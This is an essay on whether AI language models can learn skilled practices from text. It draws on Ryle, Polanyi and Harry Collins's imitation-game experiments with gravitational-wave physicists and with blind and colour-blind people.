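# Can AI systems learn a skilled practice from text, and what would show that they understand it?

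## Skill, description and understanding: the terms of the question

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers train them on a large share of what people have written, including accounts of surgery, carpentry, experimental physics and other activities the models have never taken part in. Can such a system become competent in one of these activities, and is expert-sounding talk evidence that it has? These questions are partly about machines, but they also involve an old question in philosophy and sociology about how much of a skill anyone can learn from a description of it.

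A practice is an activity whose participants share standards for doing it well. Surgery and shopkeeping are both practices. Practical competence is the ability to carry out a practice to those standards under its ordinary conditions.

Talking about cycling, judging it and doing it are different abilities. A person who can talk about it uses riders' terms correctly. If she can also judge it, she sees that a man braking in the middle of a wet bend should have braked before it. Most cyclists have all three abilities, so people readily take one as a sign of the others. But a six-year-old can ride without being able to explain any of it, and a retired coach may still judge riding well long after bad knees have stopped her from cycling.

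Tests differ in which of these they measure. A verbal test is one that people answer in words, such as an examination or an interview. A performance test is scored on what the work achieves, regardless of what anyone says about it. Many countries require both a written test and a road test for a driving licence, and passing the written test does not replace the road test.

### Knowing how and knowing that

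Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something well. In one of his examples, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of, and the opponent memorises them all. The opponent may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Telling him when to use each maxim would not solve the problem, because he could misapply that advice too.

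Ryle argued against what he called intellectualism, the view that people act intelligently because they first consider the right truths and then act on them. He argued that this view leads to an infinite regress. The version of his argument below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, with a cyclist as the example.

1. A cyclist who rounds a corner uses her knowledge of how to round corners.
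2. According to the intellectualist, that knowledge consists in knowing some proposition, for instance that one leans into the bend.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, she must first contemplate it.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something she does, so by step 1 she must use her knowledge of how to do that.
5. By step 2 this knowledge consists in knowing a second proposition, and by step 3 she must contemplate the second before she can contemplate the first.
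6. The second proposition requires a third in the same way, and so on without end. She never reaches the corner.

People do round corners, so at least one of the first three steps must be false, and Ryle thought it was the second. His own version of the argument puts more weight on the quality of the considering. People can consider a maxim shrewdly or stupidly, so if every shrewd act got its shrewdness from an earlier act of considering, the shrewdness would have no source. He compared this to a world in which nobody has any money and everybody hopes for a loan.

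Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, answer by limiting the first step to intentional actions. It then covers a clown who uses his knowledge of how to tumble to fall on purpose, but not a clumsy man who trips. Contemplation can also be unintentional, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes. It then requires no know-how, and the regress stops at step 4. Carl Ginet had already attacked step 3. He argued that people who leave a room by turning the knob and pushing act on their knowledge that the door opens that way, without putting the proposition to themselves.

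These replies refute the numbered argument, but it is less clear whether they refute Ryle. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that if the right piece of knowledge just comes into play at the right moment, the theory has left out what it set out to explain. The chess pupil's case supports her objection, because even if the maxims came to mind automatically, he would still need the right one to come and to see what it meant for his bishop.

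Intellectualists must also explain what the pupil lacks. On Stanley and Williamson's 2001 account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she grasps this "under a practical mode of presentation". Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, shows why the last phrase is needed with the example of Sue, who has read lots of books about riding a bicycle. Sue may know many truths about how it is done and still fall off. Critics find the phrase obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces the ability that the theory was supposed to explain.

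Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the phrase by using computer programs as a model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. A program breaks a task into steps that the machine can already execute. On her account, to represent a task practically is to have it as instructions one can carry out. A sentence such as "tie off the artery" can therefore be practical knowledge for a surgeon but only a fact about surgery for everyone else. A description will then help a learner only as far as the learner can already perform the elementary steps. A language model's elementary steps are steps in producing text, so one would expect descriptions to help it more with drafting contracts than with suturing.

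In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) move some way from the intellectualist idea of a stock of truths. They define skill at an activity as a disposition to form the knowledge that guides particular instances of it. The definition is meant to answer the objection that experts cope with situations no rulebook foresaw, as when a surgeon adjusts to a complication that a novice who has read the same journals would mishandle. On their theory, a good conversationalist's skill gives her the knowledge that she should speak now and, a minute later, that she should stop, without a general formula for when to speak. They still call this knowledge propositional, which Ryle would not have done. But they accept that general knowledge acquired beforehand, which is what a textbook offers, could not guide an archer drawing a particular bow in a particular wind, and this brings them closer to Ryle on the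 point that matters for learning from text.

Philosophers also disagree about whether knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms in an accident can no longer play, yet many philosophers would say that she still knows how to. Others answer that she keeps the general ability and lacks only the circumstances for using it. A ski instructor who understands a stunt perfectly but has never been able to perform it knows how one does it, though it is doubtful that he knows how to do it himself. A language model that can describe a surgical operation is more like the instructor than the pianist because it has never operated, so its lack of hands is not the only reason it cannot perform surgery.

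### What people know and do not say

If skill is more than knowing a set of truths, some of what skilled people know may be missing from anything they write. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, built a theory of knowledge around this idea. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. For example, Polanyi observed that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still be able to ride.

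Polanyi's explanation rests on two kinds of awareness. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his awareness of the bat and of his own muscles. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Polanyi called the first kind of awareness "focal" and the second "subsidiary", and held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. People can report what they attend to but often can't report what they rely on, and they disrupt their performance when they turn to examine it.

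The theory covers judgement as well as movement. Polanyi wrote that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of the syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded a shock, so a verbal test would not have detected what they had learned.

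One objection is that people teach skills partly in words, and that researchers can film a skilled movement and write down its parts. Polanyi replied that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by his own intelligent effort, and that someone who has learned the fragments of a skill must still discover the knack of combining them. This reply is convincing for a single pupil with a single manual, but it does not show how wide the gap must be for a learner that can compare millions of worked cases, a kind of learner Polanyi had no reason to consider.

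Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people leave it out because they want to keep it secret, misjudge what the listener lacks, or have not noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and an individual keeps it by taking part in that community's life. Riding in traffic requires collective tacit knowledge, because what a driver means by slowing down or catching a cyclist's eye differs between cities and changes over the years.

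Collins found the standard example of the relational kind in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser. A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser sends a powerful electrical discharge across a tube of gas at ordinary air pressure. Published articles described the device, and its circuit was simple, but no laboratory in his study built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one running.

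One obstacle was the length of the lead between a capacitor and an electrode. On a circuit diagram, a line shows that the two connect, but its length means nothing. In the apparatus, a long lead slows the pulse of current, and the gas then tends to spark instead of discharging evenly. A builder who put the heavy capacitors wherever they fitted best and ran a lead up to the electrode had followed the diagram exactly, but the laser did not work. A builder who had copied the layout of a working machine had a short lead, quite possibly without knowing that it was important. The requirement for a short lead went unwritten because nobody had realized it needed writing down, not because anyone was hiding it.

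Once someone understood the trouble, a single sentence fixed it. A system that learns from text lacks relational tacit knowledge until someone writes it down, and may have it soon afterwards. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes the same change in science generally. Scientists first talk to others, often beside the equipment, to pass on what they need to repeat an experiment. As a field matures, scientists write some of this down, though never all. Writing things down would not be enough for the other two kinds of tacit knowledge. Engineers can write down the mechanics of balancing a bicycle and build a machine that uses them, but a person who reads the equations still falls off. A written guide to the manners of traffic starts to go out of date when its author stops riding.

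### Speaking a practice and carrying it out

Collins's research also raised the possibility that a person might learn to understand a practice by talking with its members, without ever joining in the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace this idea to the 1990s. Contributory expertise is the ability to contribute to a practice by doing its work. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a practice and the understanding that comes with it, which a person can have without being able to do the work.

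Their argument starts from the relation between a community and its members. People who share a practice develop a practice language, a way of talking that grows out of what they do. The group could not have developed this language without doing the work, but an individual can learn it from the others' talk. Collins illustrates this with a talking lion. Lions as a group would have no word for chairs as people know them, because their knees do not bend the right way for sitting. But a lion cub that was capable of speech and raised among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do and to recognise one.

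Collins and Evans use "understanding" in a restricted sense, to mean the kind that shows in conversation. They deny that anyone can learn to carry out a practice by conversation, but they hold that a fluent outsider's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They thus treat judging, like talking, as something a person can learn without doing the practice. This claim needs evidence, since an outsider might learn to sound right about a wet bend without being right about it. They take it furthest in the strong interactional hypothesis, the conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, match full practitioners in any test that uses only language.

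Collins and Evans make two qualifications that bear on machines. First, they see language as a social activity full of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by spending time in conversation, rather than as a list of propositions, so reading the literature does not automatically qualify someone. Second, they suspect that the practice language of someone who stops talking to practitioners will wither or become distorted. Collins long held that computers could not be intelligent, whether or not they had bodies, because they could not be socialised. In 2026 Collins and Thorne grant that neural networks come much closer than earlier AI to embedding themselves in human society, but maintain that the embedding is still incomplete.

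The usual way to test for interactional expertise is an imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1950. In Turing's first version, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. The judge may ask about anything, but typing keeps voice and appearance from affecting the decision. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and proposed this question as a replacement for the vague one of whether machines can think. Sociologists have gone back to the version with only people. A judge who belongs to a group questions a genuine member and a pretender, and if the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has learned to talk as members do. People have disagreed since Turing's paper about what else success would show, for a person or a machine.

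### What "text alone" contains

A language model might seem to be the extreme case of an outsider who has only words to go on. The way developers train one makes the case less simple. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position *i* in a passage, the network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

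P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Given "To be or not to", for example, the network learns to assign most of the probability to "be". Repeating this process over the whole collection produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

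In the second stage, posttraining, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers. Many now add feedback training, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from the first stage that such a system merely predicts tokens. Training on prediction shaped the network, but we have to investigate what the network can do as a result.

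The phrase "learning from text alone" can blur the differences between three sources, which chess illustrates. Handbooks describe how to play, through openings and maxims. Written records of games contain the moves themselves as text. The learner's own games provide practice, with wins and losses. Ryle's pupil received only the handbook, whereas a model trained on thousands of recorded games has also been given many examples of actual play. Millière and Buckner do not find it very mysterious that such a model produces plausible moves.

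Practices vary in how much each source can supply. Programs, proofs and contracts are themselves text, so a model's training data can include both the work and descriptions of it. Surgery is a physical practice, so its written record consists of descriptions, and if Ryle and Polanyi are right, these leave out much of what surgeons know. A model's competence in programming is therefore weak evidence that it could learn surgery by reading.

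Ryle thought feedback was indispensable to learning a skill. He wrote that teachers can tell pupils truths, but pupils acquire methods through exercises corrected by criticism. He distinguished drill, which teaches a circus seal its tricks, from training, which enables a recruit to judge his own shooting and correct his own mistakes. Training a model with feedback might produce either drilled habits or this ability to judge and correct its own work. A high score on the kind of task the model has practised is not enough to establish which it has learned. Testing it on new kinds of task, or giving it a chance to find its own errors, would be more informative.

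The same caution applies to answers in words. Millière and Buckner, using terms from cognitive science, treat a system's performance on a test as evidence of competence that further evidence can overturn. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may rely on a superficial pattern that correlates with the right answers, and it may then fail when the examiner changes a trivial detail. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Ryle illustrated the first problem with a man who can recite a table of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when someone tells him how far it is from Henley. Ryle called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as against "workshop-possession". A well-designed verbal test can distinguish the two by including questions whose answers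 are not in the table.

Most current AI systems learn from images and from feedback on their own attempts, as well as from text. Few of them test only what descriptions can teach, and when one succeeds at a practice, we can seldom tell which source was responsible. A similar problem arises with people. Collins and Evans point out that confirming their hypothesis would require showing that a person who passed as a practitioner had learned only from language, a condition they call rare and very easy to forget.

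## A sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist

Harry Collins tried the imitation game on himself. In 1972, as part of his doctorate in sociology, he began interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by violent events such as collisions between black holes. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes travelling to nearly all their conferences and workshops and talking physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus, but he thought he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

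### Seven questions and nine judges

In the first test, in the mid-2000s, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist from the field each answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the two sets of answers without names and were asked which set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

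That is Collins's own count, and UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gives the same figures in its summary of the report in *Nature*. Other versions spread at the time. Orzel (2006) wrote in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* that seven of the nine had picked Collins. Rivelles (2006) reported seven votes for Collins, one for the physicist and one undecided in *Another hoax in physics?*. The difference matters because seven undecided judges suggest that the two sets of answers were about equally good, while seven votes for Collins would suggest that something about the physicist's answers put the judges off. Orzel thought that Collins won votes by avoiding mathematics, while the physicist used more jargon and seemed to be trying too hard. If that is why two judges chose Collins, their votes are weak evidence about anyone's grasp of physics.

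The questions were technical. Physicists were then using two main kinds of detector. A bar is a heavy metal cylinder that a passing wave should set ringing. An interferometer is L-shaped and sends laser light along its two arms to mirrors at the ends, so that physicists can compare the arms' lengths. One question was whether a bar keeps ringing, and an interferometer's mirrors keep moving, after a burst of waves has passed. Both respondents said that the bar keeps ringing but the mirrors stop.

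Another question, which took more thought, was about a hypothetical wave. In Einstein's theory, a wave stretches a ring of particles in one direction while squeezing it in the other. Could an interferometer detect a wave that makes the ring grow and shrink but stay circular? One respondent said yes, if one added the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them. The other said that it depended on the direction of the source, and that a source anywhere on the plane that bisects the angle between the arms would produce no signal. Slides that Collins prepared for a talk at Caltech, under the name of the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, show the answers side by side as A and B without marking which are his, so readers can get some idea of how hard it was for the judges to tell them apart.

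Collins told an interviewer for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that some of the questions were new to him and frightened him, but he found he could work out the answers. If so, he differed from Ryle's man with the table of road distances, who could only repeat what he had stored.

The organisers narrowed the test. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and nobody asked anything personal, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate or what he wore. They also edited the answers to remove obvious marks of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Leaving out biography and style is reasonable if the aim is to test understanding of physics, but leaving out mathematics is harder to justify because calculation is part of what physicists do.

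Orzel, himself a physicist, objected on this ground. He argued that neither he nor Collins could calculate the signal from an odd arrangement of colliding neutron stars, and that good science writers without physics degrees explain physics in words all the time. Collins and Evans defend the ban by saying that physicists do not calculate while they are talking in meetings, refereeing papers or judging grant proposals, and that many physicists need no mathematics at all. The reviewer of their book in Physics World ("Spot the physicist") found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who assured him that mathematics was central to his work. The ban therefore limits the result to the physics that physicists conduct in words, which is a large part of the field, but nobody has shown that it can stand in for the rest.

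The nine votes are also weaker evidence than nine separate trials would be, because all the judges read the same two sets of answers. If the physicist had written more plainly or more carelessly, most of the votes might have changed. With only two respondents, the test could not show whether an astronomer, or any well-read outsider, would have done just as well.

### Eight questions and some comparisons

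The second test supplied those comparisons. By 2015 Collins was attending about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he suspected his expertise had faded. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff, set eight new questions. One was about how ten times more laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies, and another was about which kinds of telescope astronomers should point at the source of a signal if they heard of the signal a day late.

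Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the physicists' department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and scored each one 4 ("knows GW physics"), 3 ("understands"), 2 ("unconvincing") or 1 ("does not know GW physics"). A respondent's total could range from 8 to 32. The table gives Collins's results and the averages for each group.

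| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew his work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

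The specialists rated Collins two points below the physicists and six above the astronomers. His answers averaged 3.1, or "understands", while the astronomers' averaged 2.4. The astronomer who did best said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review and policy committees, and popular articles. His work as an experimental astronomer also helped with the questions about noise. A career in a neighbouring science, with some reading, thus helped less with these questions than years of conversation with the specialists. This weakens the suggestion that qualitative questions are easy for anyone who knows some physics.

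The sample was still tiny. Collins gives only an average for the three physicists, so we can't tell whether his 25 fell within their range or below it. A later result is awkward for him. He asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern to mark the same answers. One scored every group between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25, the astronomers and the social scientists 18 each, and Collins 19. Collins finds this puzzling and wonders whether style played a part. The second marker may have been responding to a physicist's manner, which specialist markers could ignore, but one marker's scores are too few to tell.

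The two social scientists who did not know the field gave everyone between 17 and 20. They could not tell specialists from people whom the specialists found barely convincing. An imitation game therefore needs judges who know the field, and a layman's impression that someone talks like an expert is very weak evidence that they do.

Collins also marked the answers himself, which tested his judgement as well as his ability to talk. He ranked the other groups in the same order as the specialists did, with even larger gaps between their scores. He argues that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as producing one. But he gave himself 28 and the physicists 23, and when he examined the difference he found real mistakes.

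The most instructive one concerned why the designers of a proposed detector, the Einstein Telescope, wanted to put it underground. Collins thought the main reason was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. He would have been right a decade earlier. Physicists had since found this effect to be small and now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground, which also change the gravitational pull on the mirrors but which a detector can escape only at much greater depth. Collins had missed this change and could not tell from what he knew that his understanding was out of date, so he marked the physicists down for being correct.

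He thinks a short conversation could repair this kind of lapse. But he had also lost much of his familiarity with the physicists, which would take years to recover. When the first detection of gravitational waves came in September 2015, he saved 104 of their emails from the first two days and counted 45 senders, of whom he roughly knew 20. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He had the full text of every message, but when he didn't know the sender, he often could not tell how seriously to take it.

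### An argument about noise

In both games Collins answered questions that someone else had set. In 2000 he had argued more freely with Barry Barish, the director of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), and Collins and Evans print part of the transcript. LIGO's detectors have arms four kilometres long, but physicists had tested the technology on a prototype with 40-metre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought they needed to do more basic research on the prototype's noise (disturbances that can hide a signal) before anyone could build the big detectors with confidence. Collins put a case based on Spero's to Barish.

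Barish replied with an argument from scale. A wave changes the length of a detector's arm in proportion to the arm's length:

ΔL = h × L

Here L is the length of the arm, ΔL is the change in that length and h is the strength of the wave. The prototype could already register movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Even if LIGO could register nothing smaller, its arms were a hundred times longer, so it could detect waves a hundred times weaker. The physicists had already reduced the noise nearly to the level they needed, so there could not be a large unknown source of noise, and Barish called the remaining work engineering.

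In the version in his book, Collins interrupted the transcript at this point. He told readers that they should have been able to follow the argument so far, and challenged them to work out what he had said next. Most people who have followed Barish's reasoning will have no reply to it.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a technique that sends escaping laser light back into the interferometer. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO needed power recycling if the extra length was enough. Barish explained that the larger machine needed more light to overcome shot noise, the random variation caused by light arriving as separate photons. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration of the machine. "Of course," said Barish, but he distinguished this technical noise, which he described as boring and hard work to remove, from fundamental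 noise.

Collins had found a hidden assumption in the expert's reasoning. The prototype's performance was a guide to LIGO's only if the two machines worked in the same way, and they would not. To notice this, he had to know what power recycling was, that LIGO would use it and the prototype had not, and that such a difference could matter for noise. He could have learned only the first of these from a glossary. This took judgement as well as the ability to talk about the field, since he identified a weak point in an expert's argument and got the expert to concede part of the objection.

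The general line of attack was Spero's, however, and Collins then cited Robbie Vogt, a former director of LIGO, who had said that unexpected noise appeared whenever physicists changed an interferometer's configuration. Barish did not change his mind. The transcript doesn't show how much Collins worked out on the spot and how much he had picked up from the physicists' quarrels.

Collins did not think the exchange entitled him to a say in how to build LIGO. He wrote that "nothing turns on what I think", whereas Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it. But Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

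### From fluent talk to sound judgement

Collins and Evans now call the reasoning behind the talking lion the separation principle. According to this principle, an individual can acquire from language alone an understanding that the community could form only through language and practice together. The strong interactional hypothesis is the most extreme form of this principle.

They offer the hypothesis as a bold conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, useful because it gives researchers something definite to refute. They did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people, and were surprised when it survived. They have since said that it needs modification for certain congenital conditions that affect early brain development. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) draw a more modest conclusion from imitation games, some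 with colour-blind people. They found that people well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable in talk from people who also shared its practice, while those who were not well socialised could be told apart.

Collins and Evans also make the stronger claim that a fluent outsider can judge as well as a practitioner, and much of how science is run seems to depend on this being true. Peer reviewers assess experiments they have never performed, and managers of large projects choose between designs they could not build. Outside science, some coaches train athletes in sports they do not play. Specialists on any large project must coordinate with colleagues whose jobs they cannot do, and Collins and Evans think they can do this only by learning one another's language.

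One of their examples is Francis Halzen, who started and directed IceCube, a $270 million detector made of a cubic kilometre of instrumented ice at the South Pole. Halzen is a theoretician with no special skill in building apparatus, and he had never been to the Pole. He often visited the laboratory in Wisconsin where engineers were making the components, but he told Collins that he went because he needed to talk to the engineers, not to be near the equipment.

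But Halzen is a physicist, and most of the people in these examples have practised something close to what they judge. Collins and Evans call this "referred expertise", meaning experience from one field that someone applies in another. They admit it is unclear whether project managers judge from fluency alone or from referred expertise. The Physics World reviewer thought referred expertise was much more important. He would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist has done physics and can handle mathematics, instruments and data.

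Collins's second test supports him on part of this dispute. The astronomers gave worse answers than he did, and the two physicists from elsewhere were poor at telling good answers from weak ones. But a referee must also check an author's calculations, and the questions did not test that. The examples of managers and reviewers show that people can judge work well without being able to do that particular work. They are much weaker evidence that someone with no experience of any related practice could judge it well.

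### What passing shows about the person who passes

Collins learned by conversation, and he and Evans do not accept reading or classroom teaching as a substitute. Collins also tried to learn the physics of amorphous semiconductors, solids whose atoms form no regular lattice, but failed. This failure does not refute the strong interactional hypothesis, because its defenders can reply that he had not spent enough time with the field's experts. Collins and Evans acknowledge that this makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a critic must show that the person who failed had every opportunity to learn.

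The philosopher Mads Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), saw no reason in principle why people could not acquire a basic level of interactional expertise from written sources alone, without talking to experts. He found the distinction between interactional and contributory expertise fruitful, but thought Collins and Evans had drawn it inconsistently and vaguely. He also separated interactional expertise from what he called imitational expertise, the ability to pass an imitation game by giving answers like an expert's. A person can work with experts without sounding like them, and even while attaching different meanings to the same terms.

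Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, reply that an interactional expert shares the specialists' meanings by definition, and that nobody can acquire these meanings without immersion in the group. They concede that a student can find the unwritten trick in a physics problem by persistence or by asking classmates, and that someone working alone might in theory match the experts' technical proficiency. But they argue that the solitary learner lacks collective tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which problems matter and which papers are out of date. People who know only the published literature make these distinctions less reliably, sometimes with serious consequences.

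Part of this reply is true only by definition, because if interactional expertise includes immersion, someone who has only read about a field cannot have it, however well they answer questions. The rest is a factual claim that such readers will make characteristic mistakes, which researchers can test by asking them about the relevance and standing of published work. Collins's trouble with the emails and his error about the Einstein Telescope both support this claim, though the error also shows that someone who was once immersed can make the same kind of mistake. Goddiksen's distinction also holds in a modest form, because someone who gives expert-sounding answers to seven questions might still disagree with experts on an eighth.

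Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy objected in 2014 that the imitation game sets an impossibly high standard. They preferred a 2002 definition, which counts anyone who can interact interestingly with practitioners as an interactional expert. This would let scientists recognise useful knowledge in patients, local residents and others who could never pass for specialists. Selinger and Mix had complained in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins was already stretching the category too broadly by putting activists, journalists and sociologists on the same level.

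Collins and Evans reply to Plaisance and Kennedy that they never made passing the game a condition of having the expertise. Real games are messy, and most of their experiments compare the pass rates of groups, which reveal little about any one person. But they reject the looser definition because it would not exclude people who only think they understand. Their example is the parents who blamed the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine for their children's autism. These parents were deeply interested in the subject and spoke about it with conviction, but in Collins and Evans's view they had no technical expertise in vaccine safety. They add that laypeople often have something to offer scientists, but that it is usually their own practical experience rather than fluency in the science.

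Instead of running an actual game, they suggest asking how long a person has spent among the specialists and whether that person could pass under ideal conditions. The first question is a useful check, but the second relies on self-assessment, which Collins and Evans distrust in the vaccine campaigners. Self-assessment would have misled Collins about the Einstein Telescope, since he was confident that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He discovered his mistake by comparing his answer with theirs and then making inquiries. People may have the expertise without passing a game, but some outside test is needed to show that they have it.

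### Whether the laboratory visits mattered

In 2016 Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had written his doctorate under Collins and Evans and co-authored their 2006 experiments, raised a different difficulty with Francisco Lima. They argue that what people understand of a practice depends on how they encountered it: by hearing practitioners talk, by also seeing them work, or by doing the work themselves. They say there is no example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone. Collins visited all the detectors, so his expertise is not an example either.

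Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that seeing a practice may be an efficient way to learn its language but not the only way. Ribeiro and Lima's evidence included trainees and translators who had found site visits helpful, but it did not show that they couldn't have learned the same language through longer conversation. They add that a visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees miles of concrete cover, steel tubes wrapped in yellow insulation, and a control room with screens that Collins mostly could not interpret. Nothing in the scene explains how the machine detects a wave. The visits did bring Collins close to people he needed to talk to, and gave him small things to chat about, such as the sunset over Rattlesnake Mountain seen from the Hanford site.

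Collins and Evans concede that Collins may have learned some physics directly on one visit, to the TAMA interferometer in Tokyo. The instrument had unexplained noise, which many physicists blamed on stray light bouncing off the inside of its beam tube. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube had no effect on the output. At a conference in Kyoto, Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, repeated the stray-light explanation, and Collins talked him out of it by describing the shaking. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself. Collins and Evans think this doesn't matter, because Sanders certainly had not shaken it, and he changed his mind on hearing about it.

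The story is good evidence that one person can pass on an experimental result to another in words. But Sanders managed a project that was building interferometers and already knew what a beam tube was and why shaking one should matter, so he needed only one new fact. Ribeiro and Lima ask how anyone acquires the background needed to understand such a fact. Collins cannot settle that question from his own case, because he heard the physicists talk and saw their machines during the same years. Collins and Evans therefore put more weight on people who have spent their lives hearing about things they cannot see.

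## Talking about senses and movements one does not have

Every day, people who have been blind since infancy hear sighted people talk about what they see, and colour-blind people hear others talk about red and green. If people can learn to talk like members of a group from conversation alone, both groups should be able to pass as members of the majority. They have had far longer to learn than Collins had with the physicists.

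### Passing as sighted

Collins and Evans began these games in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. They later ran them with people who had been blind from a very early age. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *The Modified Imitation Game*. The judge made up the questions, usually six to eight, and saw both typed answers to each before deciding who was pretending. When a blind person was pretending to be sighted, the judge and the genuine respondent were both sighted.

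One judge asked about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks a tennis ball and shows whether it landed in. The first respondent said it did not really change the experience of watching. He recalled that its error in cricket was two to four millimetres, and doubted that a line judge could tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre beyond it. The second said Hawk-Eye could make the game more interesting, and that a line judge's accuracy would depend on the speed of the ball and where they were standing.

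Four more judges read this exchange and split two against two over which respondent was blind. One thought the first respondent had revealed his blindness when he discussed how people judge a ball's flight, and another could not believe that a sighted person would say, as he did, that Hawk-Eye made no difference to viewing. The third thought his details were too specific for a blind person to have learned from audio news, and the fourth found the other respondent suspiciously unfamiliar with Hawk-Eye.

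Collins and Evans summarise such verdicts as an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts

Verdicts that amount to "don't know" count only in the total. If 12 of 20 judges are right, four are wrong and four are unsure, the ratio is 0.4. Guessing gives a ratio of about 0, and a ratio of 1 means that every judge was right. Collins's slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give these results:

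| Groups | Rarer group pretends to belong to the commoner | Commoner group pretends to belong to the rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind and colour-sighted people | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| People with and without perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.13 | 0.86 |

If no judge had been unsure, a ratio of 0.86 would mean that 93 per cent of the judges were right, and a ratio of 0.13 would mean that about 57 per cent were.

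The low ratios are informative only because the same procedure also produced high ones. Judges may miss a pretender because he talks just as they do, but also because they asked dull questions or because typed answers reveal too little. When sighted people pretended to be blind, blind judges caught nearly all of them, so the procedure can catch a pretender who does not know how the group talks. Most sighted people spend little time among blind people and have had little chance to learn.

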